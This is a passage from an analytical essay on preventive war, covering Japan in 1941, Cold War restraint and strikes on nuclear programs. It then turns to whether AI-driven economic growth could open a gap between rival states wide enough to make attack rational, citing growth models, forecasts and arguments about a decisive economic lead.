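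To move an output ratio that far in three years, the American economy would have had to grow by about 35% a year while Japan's grew by 2%. A state's military stock normally lags behind its output, but only if the state keeps spending a similar share on defense. The United States had a very large economy and a small military budget, so it could produce a large shift by deciding to arm. Japan faced a deadline because the American economy was already so large, and it could have faced the same deadline even if that economy had not been growing.

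Oil gave Japan a second and more urgent deadline. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, froze Japan's assets and stopped selling it oil. At the end of that month, the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that reserves would last two years, or eighteen months if war broke out. In September he compared Japan to a patient who would slowly die without a dangerous operation. Japan's leaders knew that the United States was far stronger and that a long war would probably go badly. They attacked because they expected to be unable to fight at all if they waited.

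The embargo was a response to Japan's conquests. Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and it could probably have regained its oil supply by withdrawing. The deadline mattered only because Japan's leaders had already ruled out withdrawal.

### Why a weak but growing state might attack

Monteiro and Debs use this case to argue that a stronger state can cause a war by holding back a weaker one's growth. In their model, a challenger invests in its economy, but a hegemon controls markets or raw materials that the challenger needs. The hegemon can't credibly promise not to exploit that control later, so the challenger expects to keep only the gains it could win by force and invests less than it otherwise would.

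Suppose output is twice the square root of investment. A challenger that expects to keep all its output invests 1 unit and produces 2, for a gain of 1 after subtracting the investment. If it expects to keep only 60%, it does best by investing 0.36 and producing 1.2, so the two states together gain 0.84. If it expects to keep 30%, it invests 0.09 and produces 0.6, and the joint gain falls to 0.51. A weaker challenger expects to keep less, so more of the possible gain is lost under peace. War becomes rational when this loss is larger than what the two sides would lose by fighting, because the winner can invest freely afterward.

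On this theory, weakness makes war more attractive relative to peace even though it makes victory less likely. The theory also answers Copeland's point that a rising state should wait, because waiting doesn't help a state whose rival can stop it from rising. Monteiro and Debs also apply the argument to Germany, whose economy grew from 31% of the size of America's in 1929 to 43% in 1938. Germany had depended on American loans in the 1920s, and its economy collapsed after the loans stopped. Hitler wanted an empire in eastern Europe that would free Germany from this dependence, and by 1941 he thought war with the United States was inevitable.

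The argument works better for Japan than for Germany. Secure access to markets would not have satisfied Hitler, who planned conquest and extermination in the east. Motives were mixed in Japan's case too. American officials worried that Japanese expansion would help Germany defeat the Soviet Union, and they imposed the embargo to stop that expansion rather than to slow Japan's economy. Still, the theory recognizes that a state worried about a rival's growth can restrict trade instead of attacking, and that the restriction may provoke the war, which the standard models leave out.

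Monteiro and Debs expect two conditions to lower this danger. The first is that the challenger has a large economic sphere of its own, which makes it harder for a hegemon to constrain economically. This helps explain why Britain and the United States stayed at peace in the late nineteenth century. The second is the presence of trade institutions, which make it harder for a hegemon to single out one country. In 2018 they thought China's membership in the World Trade Organization would restrain Washington. The United States has since kept heavy tariffs on Chinese goods, so that protection looks weaker than they expected.

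### American restraint toward the Soviet Union and China

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. If the prospect of losing an advantage were enough to cause a preventive war, one would have been likely in this period. Some Americans wanted one. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the White House disowned the speech. About a week later the air force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week.

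NSC-68, the policy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in 1950, estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by the middle of 1954 and might then be able to launch a devastating surprise attack. NSC-68 considered a preventive war but rejected it, arguing that attacking first would be morally repugnant to many Americans and would probably not force the Soviet Union to surrender, since Soviet troops could still overrun much of Europe.

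The military judgment had some basis. The Harmon report, a classified review in 1949, concluded that the planned atomic offensive would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but would not defeat the Soviet Union. The United States also had few bombs at first, about nine in 1946 and fifty in 1948. By the time it had several hundred, the Soviet Union had a few of its own.

The question came up again under Eisenhower. In 1953 he wondered whether the endless cost of deterrence might justify starting a war. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. Eisenhower rejected the idea, and the basic security policy he approved at the end of that year explicitly ruled out preventive war.

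Throughout these debates, officials talked about bombs and bombers. The Soviet economy was only about a third the size of America's, and although it was growing somewhat faster, nobody proposed bombing the Soviet Union for that reason. It is hard to attribute this restraint to a lack of fear. American leaders believed that the Soviet Union was hostile, that the military balance was worsening, and that they knew when the danger would come, but they decided to build up their own forces instead of attacking.

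China in the early 1960s was a weaker target. Its economy had barely recovered from the famine of 1959–61, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the American debate over China's nuclear program in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb very seriously, and the military studied ways to destroy China's nuclear facilities. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Khrushchev would accept or join an attempt to stop the program, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

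State Department officials doubted that an attack was worth the trouble. Robert Johnson, who wrote the main study, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much, because the United States could still destroy China and China knew it. Bombing might only delay the program, and American intelligence wasn't sure where all the facilities were. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. They left open the possibility of joint action with the Soviet Union, but that again came to nothing, and China tested its bomb on October 16.

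The China case shows that even with a known deadline and a weak target, leaders may not attack if they think they can tolerate the result. It also shows how differently governments treat a rival's weapons and its economic growth. China's later growth changed its position relative to the United States far more than its first bomb did, but in 1964 nobody in Washington considered attacking anything except its nuclear program.

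### Attacks on weapons programs

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. The Israeli government expected Iraq to load nuclear fuel between July and September, after which bombing the reactor could spread radiation over the city. Prime Minister Menachem Begin also faced an election at the end of June and doubted that his opponents would act if they won. His argument for the strike was about the reactor rather than Iraq's economic growth. Iraq's economy had boomed on oil revenue in the 1970s, so it had been outgrowing Israel's, but by 1981 war with Iran had cut Iraq's oil exports.

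RAND calls Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor a classic preventive attack. The raid destroyed the reactor, but its longer-term effect is disputed. Iraq switched to secret methods of enriching uranium, put more people and money into the program, and may have been only a few years from a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991. Those who think the raid worked reply that Iraq might have built a bomb sooner with the reactor.

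RAND puts the 2003 invasion of Iraq in the same category, although the Bush administration called it "preemptive". American intelligence agencies estimated in October 2002 that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within a year if it obtained the material abroad, and otherwise probably between 2007 and 2009. Relative growth could not have been a reason to attack, because Iraq's economy had suffered more than a decade of sanctions. Officials acted on the nuclear deadline, which they had inferred from bad evidence. Inspectors found after the invasion that Iraq had no active nuclear program.

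Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on June 13, 2025, and American bombers struck three nuclear facilities nine days later. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and might be able to build one within months. In March, American intelligence had judged that Iran was not building a weapon, though its stock of highly enriched uranium was at a record level. The two governments therefore disagreed about how soon Iran might have a bomb less than three months before both attacked. They struck again on a larger scale in late February 2026, and their officials put more emphasis than before on Iran's missiles. Iran still had the knowledge to rebuild, as Iraq did after Osirak, and the attackers evidently did not think the first campaign had solved the problem.

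None of the attackers in these cases acted because the target's economy was growing faster, and none of the targets had a nuclear weapon. A military advantage also doesn't always lead to an attack. RAND notes that Israel decided not to strike Egypt first in October 1973, even though it stood to gain militarily, because the political damage abroad would have been too great.

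## Could AI make growth rates differ enough?

In the worked example of preventive war, an attack became rational only if the rising state grew at about 19% a year, a rate that no great power has kept up for even three years. AI might make such rates possible if machines could replace workers, because a limited supply of workers is the main thing that stops rich economies from growing faster by investing more.

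### How machines could speed up growth

Companies can use their profits to buy more machines, but an economy can't buy more people, so as each worker gets more equipment, each new machine adds less to output. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that rich countries have therefore depended for growth on techniques that make workers more productive, which have improved by about 2% a year since the industrial revolution.

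This limit would disappear if machines could do all the work, including the work of building more machines. An economy could then reinvest its output in new workers as well as new equipment, and growth would tend toward

g = s × A − d

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, A is the yearly output per unit of capital, and d is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. If s is 0.3, A is 1 and d is 0.1, the economy grows 20% a year. Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

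Growth reaches tens of percent only if A, the yearly output per unit of capital, is high. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that the American economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year and has capital worth 2.5 years of output. That makes A equal to 0.4, and the formula gives growth of 3%, about the country's current rate. So for much faster growth, machines must not only replace every worker but also be cheap compared with what they produce. With 30% saving and 10% depreciation, growth is 5% if A is 0.5, but 50% if A is 2. AI might raise A a great deal, because a chip that runs a skilled digital worker could produce more in a year than it costs.

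Growth could also accelerate. If A starts at 1 and rises by 5% a year, growth climbs from 20% to 39% within a decade, so output grows superexponentially. AI could raise A by doing research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study two feedback loops, in which better technology speeds up research and higher output pays for more of it. Growth explodes if the loops together are stronger than the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite output within six years. Infinite output is impossible, so the result is better read as a sign that the loops can be strong than as a forecast of when growth will explode.

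Natural resources would slow this process but probably not stop it soon. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, long-run growth equals the rate at which technology improves divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate. Today the main such input is labor, which receives about 67% of income, so a 1% annual improvement in technology produces 1.5% annual growth. If machines replaced labor and the only such inputs left were land and other natural resources, with 5% of income, the same rate of improvement would produce 20% growth.

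### What could hold growth back

Much of this depends on whether machines can do nearly every task. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks machines can't do "weak links", because the scarcest task limits output. A data center needs a building, a power connection and a permit as well as chips. A new drug needs trials on patients, no matter how quickly a computer suggests the molecule. Jones and Tonetti's own examples include rewiring an old building and looking after a confused patient at night.

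Economists measure the strength of weak links by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, no amount of computing can fully make up for a shortage of electricians. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of the economy's costs, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

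[1 / (1 − c)]^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2%. The next table shows the same calculation for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy. The last column spreads the gain evenly over ten years.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Total gain in output | Extra growth per year for ten years |
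|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4.1% |
| 0.61 | 87% | 6.4% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 13% |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. At that value, a state that automated all its office work perfectly while its rival automated none would raise its output relative to the rival's by less than a fifth. Even if it automated 95% of all tasks, its output would rise to only 3.6 times its earlier level, and growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back total output.

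The calculation probably understates the gain, since it keeps everyone else's work fixed. Displaced office workers could train as electricians or nurses, and robots could take over some physical work. But the calculation shows how an AI that outperforms every mathematician could leave GDP growth almost unchanged for years. The size of the gain also varies enormously with σ, whose value economists disagree about.

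### Models and forecasts

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. World growth has accelerated over the past 10,000 years. One explanation from economic theory is that more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI workers could restore it, because a richer economy could make more of them.

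Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) came to almost the opposite conclusion. It estimated that firms would profitably use AI for about 5% of tasks within ten years and save about 14% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied that other reasonable assumptions give a gain of about 0.7 percentage points every year. Acemoglu's method is sensible for the AI of 2024, but the answer depends almost entirely on how many tasks AI can do, and that number has been rising fast.

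The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the US president's economists, lists nine estimates of AI's effect on GDP. Eight assume that AI only partly replaces human labor, and the highest of these is a 45% gain after ten years. If the United States got that entire gain and a rival got nothing, the ratio of US output to the rival's would rise by 45%. In the ninth estimate, by Robin Hanson in 2001, AI can do every human task and the economy grows by at least 45% *a year*. The Council excludes AGI from its analysis, so it doesn't assess the scenario in which growth rates could differ enormously.

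Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tries to bridge the two camps with *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which provide more computing power and so let AI do more tasks. This automation raises output, part of which pays for further investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth could pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. They report that growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of those tasks.

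Bottlenecks slowed the simulated economy less than Potlogea and Ho expected. Growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, even though they assumed that investors were uncertain about AI, that AI companies captured only part of the benefit of their research, and that displaced workers couldn't find other jobs. The default settings correspond to a σ of about 0.61, twice Jones and Tonetti's figure, which implies weaker bottlenecks. But growth usually accelerated even when bottlenecks were much stricter.

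*GATE* is much less convincing about timing. With its default settings, it projects that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a hundred times what companies invested the year before. One reason for these high figures is that the model assumes AI workers can replace people in every job without needing robots. But it also leaves out AI's effect on research in general, which could make growth even faster. Epoch AI advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative description rather than a forecast.

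Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth. If AI continues the pattern of automation in American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere start to improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need a person. The numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks each industry had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic".

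*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, with σ set at 0.5. It assigns no probabilities to them.

- In the modest scenario, AI affects 4% of all tasks and the economy grows 2.4% in 2030.
- In the substantial one, it affects 12% of tasks and growth is 5.4%. Answers from a survey of nearly 11,000 American adults imply about the same rate.
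- In the extreme one, it affects 30% of tasks, more than doubles productivity on them and mostly replaces workers instead of assisting them. Growth is 15.4%.

By 2030, GDP in the extreme scenario is 32% higher than it would be without AI. The gain falls to 21% if capital is hard to expand and rises to 43% if capital can expand freely at the usual return, so construction and energy matter even over a few years. The scenarios leave out advances in robotics. They also give AI-driven research little effect by 2030, partly because research still needs physical work such as running experiments. Korinek and colleagues think the true effect is probably larger.

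Economists expect much less. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 forecasters with excellent records. The median economist expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year. Economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do almost any job in a home or factory. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. They cited the time businesses take to adopt new technology, shortages of power and chips, aging populations and the risk of war.

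A forecast of 3.5% growth is hard to reconcile with robots that can do nearly all industrial work. If the robots were cheap, the economy could build more of them, and growth would no longer depend on the number of workers. Some of the economists may have thought the robots would be expensive, or that laws and customs would keep people in most jobs. But several argued that no rich country has ever grown at double-digit rates, which is weak evidence because no country has ever had such robots.

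The table below shows how much each growth rate would change the output ratio if one state kept it up for ten years while its rival got nothing from AI and grew at 2%.

| Source and assumption | Yearly growth | Change in the output ratio over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues, 2075 | 2.5% | × 1.05 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI progress, median economist | 3.5% | × 1.2 |
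| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario, 2030 | 5.4% | × 1.4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI progress, top of economists' range | 7% | × 1.6 |
| Jones and Tonetti, economy improves like computers, 2040 | 9.6% | × 2.1 |
| Potlogea and Ho, 40% of tasks, with extra bottlenecks | 12% | × 2.5 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario, 2030 | 15.4% | × 3.4 |
| Potlogea and Ho, 30% of tasks, default settings | 20% | × 5.1 |

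Only the bottom four rows would double the ratio within a decade, and only the last passes the 19% threshold for preventive war. All four assume that automation moves much faster than it has in the economy as a whole.

### The American economy so far

AI spending already shows up in American GDP, but AI-driven productivity hardly does. The Council of Economic Advisers calculates that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. That figure measures the effect of spending on building AI, so it doesn't rule out the lowest estimates of what AI will produce, though the Council suggests it does. Much of the money also goes abroad, and Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) find that the contribution to growth shrinks once they subtract imported hardware.

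Estimates by the Harvard economist Jason Furman illustrate the difference. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's calculation that the American economy barely grew in early 2025, excluding data centers and information technology. Without the boom, some of the same workers and money would have gone into other things, so the calculation doesn't show that AI was holding up the whole economy, although many readers took it that way. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Furman estimates that building data centers has so far raised GDP by about 0.3% in total, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

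Other data support this. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of productivity that removes the effect of working people and equipment harder. That measure rose by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

Growth could still accelerate later. The Council notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all of the difference between modest and extreme growth appears after 2027, so it is too early to tell them apart using GDP figures.

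AI research itself has sped up. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes most of the speed-up to AI that helps with the research. Anthropic kept private most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

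METR also analyzed data from OpenAI in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. These findings support the research feedback loop in Davidson and colleagues' model. They came after the survey of economists, who might now give the rapid scenario more than a 14% chance. But they concern the software half of the argument, and weak links are mostly physical.

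The supply of computing power is also growing fast, though more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Newer chips are especially good at running AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Epoch AI calculated in November that the world's capacity to run these agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. No human workforce has ever grown nearly that fast, but whether the agents raise GDP depends on how much of the economy's work they can do.

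### A gap requires a rival that lags

Faster growth everywhere would not by itself shift the balance of power. Davidson's 30% and the results from *GATE* are for the whole world and don't show which country would grow faster. If AI added 20 percentage points to both American and Chinese growth, China's output would gain about 20% on America's over ten years, compared with 24% at today's rates.

The US Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could bring a second "Great Divergence", historians' name for industrial countries pulling away from the rest of the world. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's April economic report, repeats the comparison and makes American "dominance" in AI a goal. But Britain pulled away from France so slowly during the industrial revolution that a second divergence at that pace would be barely noticeable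 within a decade.

Most of the Council's evidence that countries are already diverging is about AI itself. Private investors put more than $470 billion into American AI between 2013 and 2024 and about $50 billion into AI in the European Union, but Europe isn't the rival that concerns Washington most. The Council also points out that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown 2.5% a year since late 2022, compared with 1.1% for the G7 group of rich countries. This is poor evidence that AI caused the difference, because the members differ from the G7 in many other ways.

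Two countries with identical AI could still grow at different rates if one invested more. China invests roughly 40% of its output and the United States roughly 20%. In the formula for a fully automated economy, with A at 1 and d at 0.1, those rates give annual growth of 30% for China and 10% for the United States, so the ratio of Chinese to American output would rise more than fivefold in ten years. This is only an illustration, because saving would change if returns on capital soared, and China might not use its investment as well. But the argument that full automation would favor the United States depends on an American lead in technology large enough to outweigh China's higher investment.

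America's clearest lead is in computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) reports that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia, and even Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

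A comparison of two sites doesn't measure the gap between two countries. But if the countries' total capacity also differed by a factor of 14, and grew 2.5-fold a year in both, China would reach America's present level in about three years. So even a very large gap in computing power can amount to a fairly short delay.

The faster AI makes an economy grow, the more a delay matters. Suppose two states both grow at 2% a year until AI raises the leader's growth rate, and the follower reaches the same rate some years later. The table shows the factor by which the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's has risen by then. The ratio stays constant after that.

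| Growth with AI | One-year delay | Three-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| 20% | 1.18 | 1.63 | 2.25 |
| 30% | 1.27 | 2.07 | 3.36 |

At 10% growth, even a five-year lead changes the ratio by less than China's rise did in a typical decade after 1990. At 30%, a three-year lead doubles the ratio, which was enough to make an attack rational in the earlier example. At 20%, the ratio doubles in a little over four years, but an attack becomes rational in that example only if the lead lasts about seven years, because the declining state discounts later losses. China's economy is already larger at purchasing-power parity, so the United States would need a little over two years of 20% growth to catch up if China kept growing at 4.5%.

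## Would a lead in AI keep widening, or would rivals copy it?

In the examples of delayed adoption, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's stopped rising once the follower reached the leader's steady growth rate. If growth kept accelerating instead, the ratio could keep rising every year even if the follower stayed the same number of years behind.

Tom Davidson builds an argument on this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Growth accelerates, Davidson reasons, once output can pay for more AI workers. Without trade or copying between countries, each country's output would follow

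Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is starting output, t is the number of years, and k sets how quickly growth accelerates. An economy's growth rate equals k times its current output, so the larger economy grows faster. In the table, two economies start at 100 and 80 units of output, and k is 0.0005.

| Year | Outputs | Growth rates at that moment | Output ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 80 | 5% and 4% | 1.25 |
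| 10 | 200 and 133 | 10% and 7% | 1.5 |
| 15 | 400 and 200 | 20% and 10% | 2.0 |
| 18 | 1,000 and 286 | 50% and 14% | 3.5 |
| 19 | 2,000 and 333 | 100% and 17% | 6.0 |

The ratio of the larger economy to the smaller one rises by only 20% in the first ten years, less than the 24% that China would gain on the United States over the same period at today's growth rates. It then quadruples over the next nine years.

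The smaller economy is always exactly five years behind. It produces 200 units in year 15, which the larger one did in year 10. The ratio between them grows because, as growth accelerates, five years of it multiplies output by a larger factor. How large the ratio can get depends on how fast growth eventually becomes. If growth in both economies levelled off at 20% a year, the ratio would settle at 2.5 (1.2 to the fifth power). At 50% it would settle at 7.6, and at 100% at 32. Davidson accepts that output would have to double every couple of years before one country could produce almost everything. He finds that plausible, since machines might eventually double their own numbers within weeks.

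The equation makes the larger economy's output infinite in year 20, so the equation must stop holding before then. If both economies eventually hit the same limits, the leader stops growing first and the follower catches up five years later. Davidson suggests that a leader could keep its lead by claiming resources in space while it is still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country with 90% of world output could keep that share permanently if it claimed 90% of the solar system. This is the only part of the argument that makes the lead permanent, but it lies far beyond a ten-year horizon.

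### Trade and the need for half the world

The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, but it doesn't grow eight times as fast. The two countries trade and use much of the same technology, so neither depends only on its own output for growth. Davidson accepts this objection and applies his equation to trading blocs instead of countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with one another, the rest of the world would, by his equation, grow three times as fast as the United States.

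To outgrow the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the American share above half. He points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's did, the American share would reach 73%. At purchasing-power parity, it would rise from 14.6% to 58%.

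The comparison with Britain is weaker than it looks. By Maddison's estimates, Britain's share of world output only about tripled between 1700 and 1870, and it rose eightfold only if measured from around 1500. The United States would reach half of world output at market rates if its economy tripled relative to the rest of the world. If the rest grows at 3% a year, this would take 17 years with American growth at 10% a year and seven years at 20%. A coalition could start much sooner, because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

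Trade may also slow a leader down before it reaches half of world output. Suppose a country with 25 units of output trades with the rest of the world, which has 75, and each side gains 5 units a year. The country grows by 20% and the rest of the world by about 7%. If they still split the gains equally once they are the same size, they grow at the same rate. On this view, small economies such as South Korea and Taiwan could grow much faster than the world for decades because they were small, and an economy that already makes up a large part of the world can't do the same by trading.

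The argument depends on an even split, which a country with the only advanced AI would have no reason to accept. Some growth also comes from a country's own investment, regardless of how it trades. South Korea and Taiwan slowed mainly because they had caught up with richer countries' technology, and a country already at the frontier would not slow for that reason. Trade probably narrows the difference in growth rates, but how much depends on which country has the stronger bargaining position.

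That position depends partly on what the leader has to import. No country can make advanced chips alone. The factories that make them rely on lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and a country that lost access to these machines would have to repeat decades of work. Davidson replies that a break in trade would hurt everyone. If output fell by two-thirds everywhere, a country with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half. The leader could threaten to cut off trade to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually so that its output never fell.

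The reply works only if growth is already extremely fast. An economy that has lost two-thirds of its output needs 19 months to recover if output doubles every year, but more than four years at 30% growth and more than eleven at 10%. The damage may also be unequal. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its economy and the rest of the world lost half, the two sides would end up the same size.

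Davidson also considers the objection that such a bloc could itself split. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may prefer not to form the bloc at all. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country wouldn't face the problem because its government could stop a faction from breaking away.

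### Why technology leaks

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. A leader has to discover new techniques, while its rivals can buy, imitate or steal them. This is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. Davidson also gives examples from AI. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power on its answers. The graph alone made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods.

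Physical products are even harder to protect, since a rival needs only one robot to take apart. To stop this copying, a government would have to keep its own companies from selling many of their best products abroad. That would make the country poorer in the short run, and foreign competitors would take some of the business.

AI companies also have a strong reason to operate abroad, because AI that can plan and design is worth most where there are factories and workers to carry out its plans. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI directing German employees in German factories as they build a new generation of robots. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. The German firm might keep most of the profit if several American companies competed for the contract, but if only one company had such AI, that company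 might take nearly all of it. It could perhaps also instruct its AI not to help anyone copy the technology.

Davidson's conclusion is much more cautious than his equation suggests. A country or bloc with over half of world output could outgrow the rest if it accepted short-term losses, coordinated its own companies and made a large effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any government would do this. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls against authoritarian states, though he also considers a small group that seizes power and uses obedient AI to run the government.

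### Can copying keep pace?

Copying could fail to protect the follower even if nobody tried to stop it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumes that AI speeds up progress to 10 to 100 times its pace in the industrial revolution. He expects leaks and spying to speed up much less, because they depend on people and institutions that would still work at about their present speed. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. If progress were 100 times faster than in the industrial revolution, a four-month lead would equal more than 30 years of progress at the old pace.

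Kokotajlo also answers the common objection that no single project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, every project can use all published innovations plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secret innovations is therefore ahead of every other project, even if the others together produce far more innovations.

Suppose the leading project makes 12 discoveries a year and its closest rival makes 10, and both keep them secret, while everyone else publishes a total of 80. After five years the leader can use 460 discoveries and the rival 450. The leader's advantage has grown every year, but 10 extra discoveries is a lead of only about 2%. Hoarding produces a decisive lead only if the secret discoveries are much more valuable than the published ones or speed up later research. Kokotajlo expects them to speed up research, so his argument depends on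 the same feedback as Davidson's.

During the industrial revolution, Britain passed laws to keep new machinery and expertise in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. Kokotajlo replies that one AI project would leak far less than a whole economy, and that a well-funded project could survive for years without selling anything that others might copy. This is a good reason to think that a laboratory could keep a secret for a year or two. The argument is less convincing for growth in national output, which requires an economy to use the technology in thousands of workplaces.

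Copying would be limited to human speed only if the follower relied on human copyists. If the follower's own AI can study foreign products, copying speeds up too, and it should be easier than invention because the copier starts with clues. How much this helps depends on how far behind the follower's AI is. During very rapid progress, AI six months behind the leader's might be far too weak to understand what it was copying, and any product it did copy might already be obsolete. A leader that had replaced its researchers with AI would also have fewer people who could leak its secrets.

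Much therefore depends on whether the leader can turn a short lead in software into factories before the follower catches up. Davidson considers an extreme case in which a single company tries to outgrow the world, starting with $1 trillion of machinery and nine months before rivals match its AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company's machinery would have to double every month to overtake it in time. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion by the deadline. He later came to think that much faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might improve enormously before rivals caught up.

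### RAND's model of two rival blocs

These arguments differ on which of several forces is strongest, and *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) puts those forces into one model. The title is RAND's term for a lead that reinforces itself until the rival can't restore the balance in any useful time. The definition depends on whether the gap is growing as well as on its size, so a small lead may become decisive if it keeps growing, while a large one that is shrinking doesn't qualify.

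The model follows a leading and a following bloc. It measures each gap between them as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how good the two blocs' AI is. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how widely they use it. The hardware gap, h, covers the chips, data centers and power to run it. Once the leader's temporary head start has ended, these gaps change each year as follows:

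change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = λz × z + ρ × x

change in h = λh × h + μ × y

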